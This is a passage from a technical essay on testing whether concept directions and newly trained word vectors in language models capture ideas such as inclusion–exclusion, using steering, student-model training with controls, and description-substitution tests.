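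The neurons from AIME also raised the number of HumanEval programming problems solved from 115 to 120 out of 149, compared with 118 for neurons chosen from programming solutions. Dong and colleagues take this as evidence of reasoning mechanisms that many tasks share. But such broad transfer is also a reason to doubt that the neurons represent a specific concept. An idea that solves competition problems about counting or geometry should not help equally with short Python functions, whereas a tendency to check work or to avoid getting stuck could help with both. The steered solutions were not consistently longer, so extra length can't explain the gains, but confidence and other general habits could.

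### Teaching a student model

No published study appears to have used outcome labels to run the whole AlphaZero procedure on a language model, so the evidence on teaching comes from research with other aims.

As in the chess study, the researcher could train a student, here a small model that usually fails to correct for overlaps, on the solutions that score highest along the inclusion–exclusion direction. A control student would learn from other correct solutions to the same problems, with the same total length. If the direction represents inclusion–exclusion, the first student should do better than the control on new problems with overlapping groups, but no better on problems without them.

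A researcher could test a direction by comparing learning curves, to see whether a student model learns an idea from fewer examples when the direction is used to choose them than when they are random correct solutions. *Nothing from Something* (Zeng, Griffiths and Lake, 2026) tested whether models the size of GPT-2 could discover the number zero. The models could not do so without examples, but they improved substantially after training on tens or hundreds of them. Models first trained on ordinary language needed about half as many.

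Without the control student, an improvement would be hard to interpret, because a student can improve for reasons unrelated to the property used to select its training examples. *Hint Tuning* (2026) reports that a model learned more from 1,000 solutions of mixed quality than from only the 421 correct ones. This may be partly because the larger set had more than twice as many examples. The paper's own explanation is that incorrect solutions still demonstrate useful habits, such as breaking a problem into parts, and that keeping only correct ones removes many long attempts at hard problems.

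### Teaching a new word

A researcher could also teach the model the concept by adding a new word, as Hewitt and colleagues do. Only the word's vector is trained, so everything the model learns about the concept has to fit into that vector. The researcher could train the word on solutions that score highly along the inclusion–exclusion direction, then use it to ask for a solution of that kind to a new problem.

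Hewitt and colleagues ran an experiment that resembles learning from a verifier, because a score defined the concept and no one had to describe it. They trained a new word on responses that were more probable under a stronger model than a reference response was. With the new word, 67% of Gemma-3-4B-IT's responses met this standard, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. But 63% of the responses to the new word were also short, compared with 47% for the examples. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that the word's meaning came partly from short responses, although it didn't shorten responses in every combination they tried. Training a word on correct solutions could produce a similar shortcut.

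To test a model's description of a new word, the researchers replace the word in the prompt with the description and measure how much of the word's effect the description reproduces. On average across seven simple concepts, the new words moved the model's behaviour 92% of the way from its usual responses to the training examples. Summaries of the model's descriptions moved it 83% of the way, and the first synonym it gave moved it only 25%. Some descriptions change models' behaviour in ways that don't make sense to people. For instance, Gemma's synonym "lack" also cut the median response of a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4.

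The concept for wrong answers is the most relevant of the seven to outcome labels. Hewitt and colleagues trained it on answers that another model had made wrong on purpose. Gemma described them as incomplete and incoherent, with truncated sentences and missing words. A judge rated the model's answers to a prompt based on these descriptions as even more wrong than the training examples. The description therefore passed the test, but it covers only how to give a useless answer, not what goes wrong in a serious attempt.

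The wording of the training prompts may limit what can be learned from a new word. Hewitt and colleagues mostly trained their words in requests such as "Give me a … answer". *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) describes a later version that uses several forms of question, including choices between an example with the trait and one without it, and trains the model to write the new word as well as read it. With a word for inclusion–exclusion, a researcher could show the model two solutions to an unfamiliar problem and ask which one the word describes. One solution would use inclusion–exclusion but make a subtraction slip, and the other would reach the right answer by counting last digits. If the model chose the first, the word would have to mean something other than "correct".
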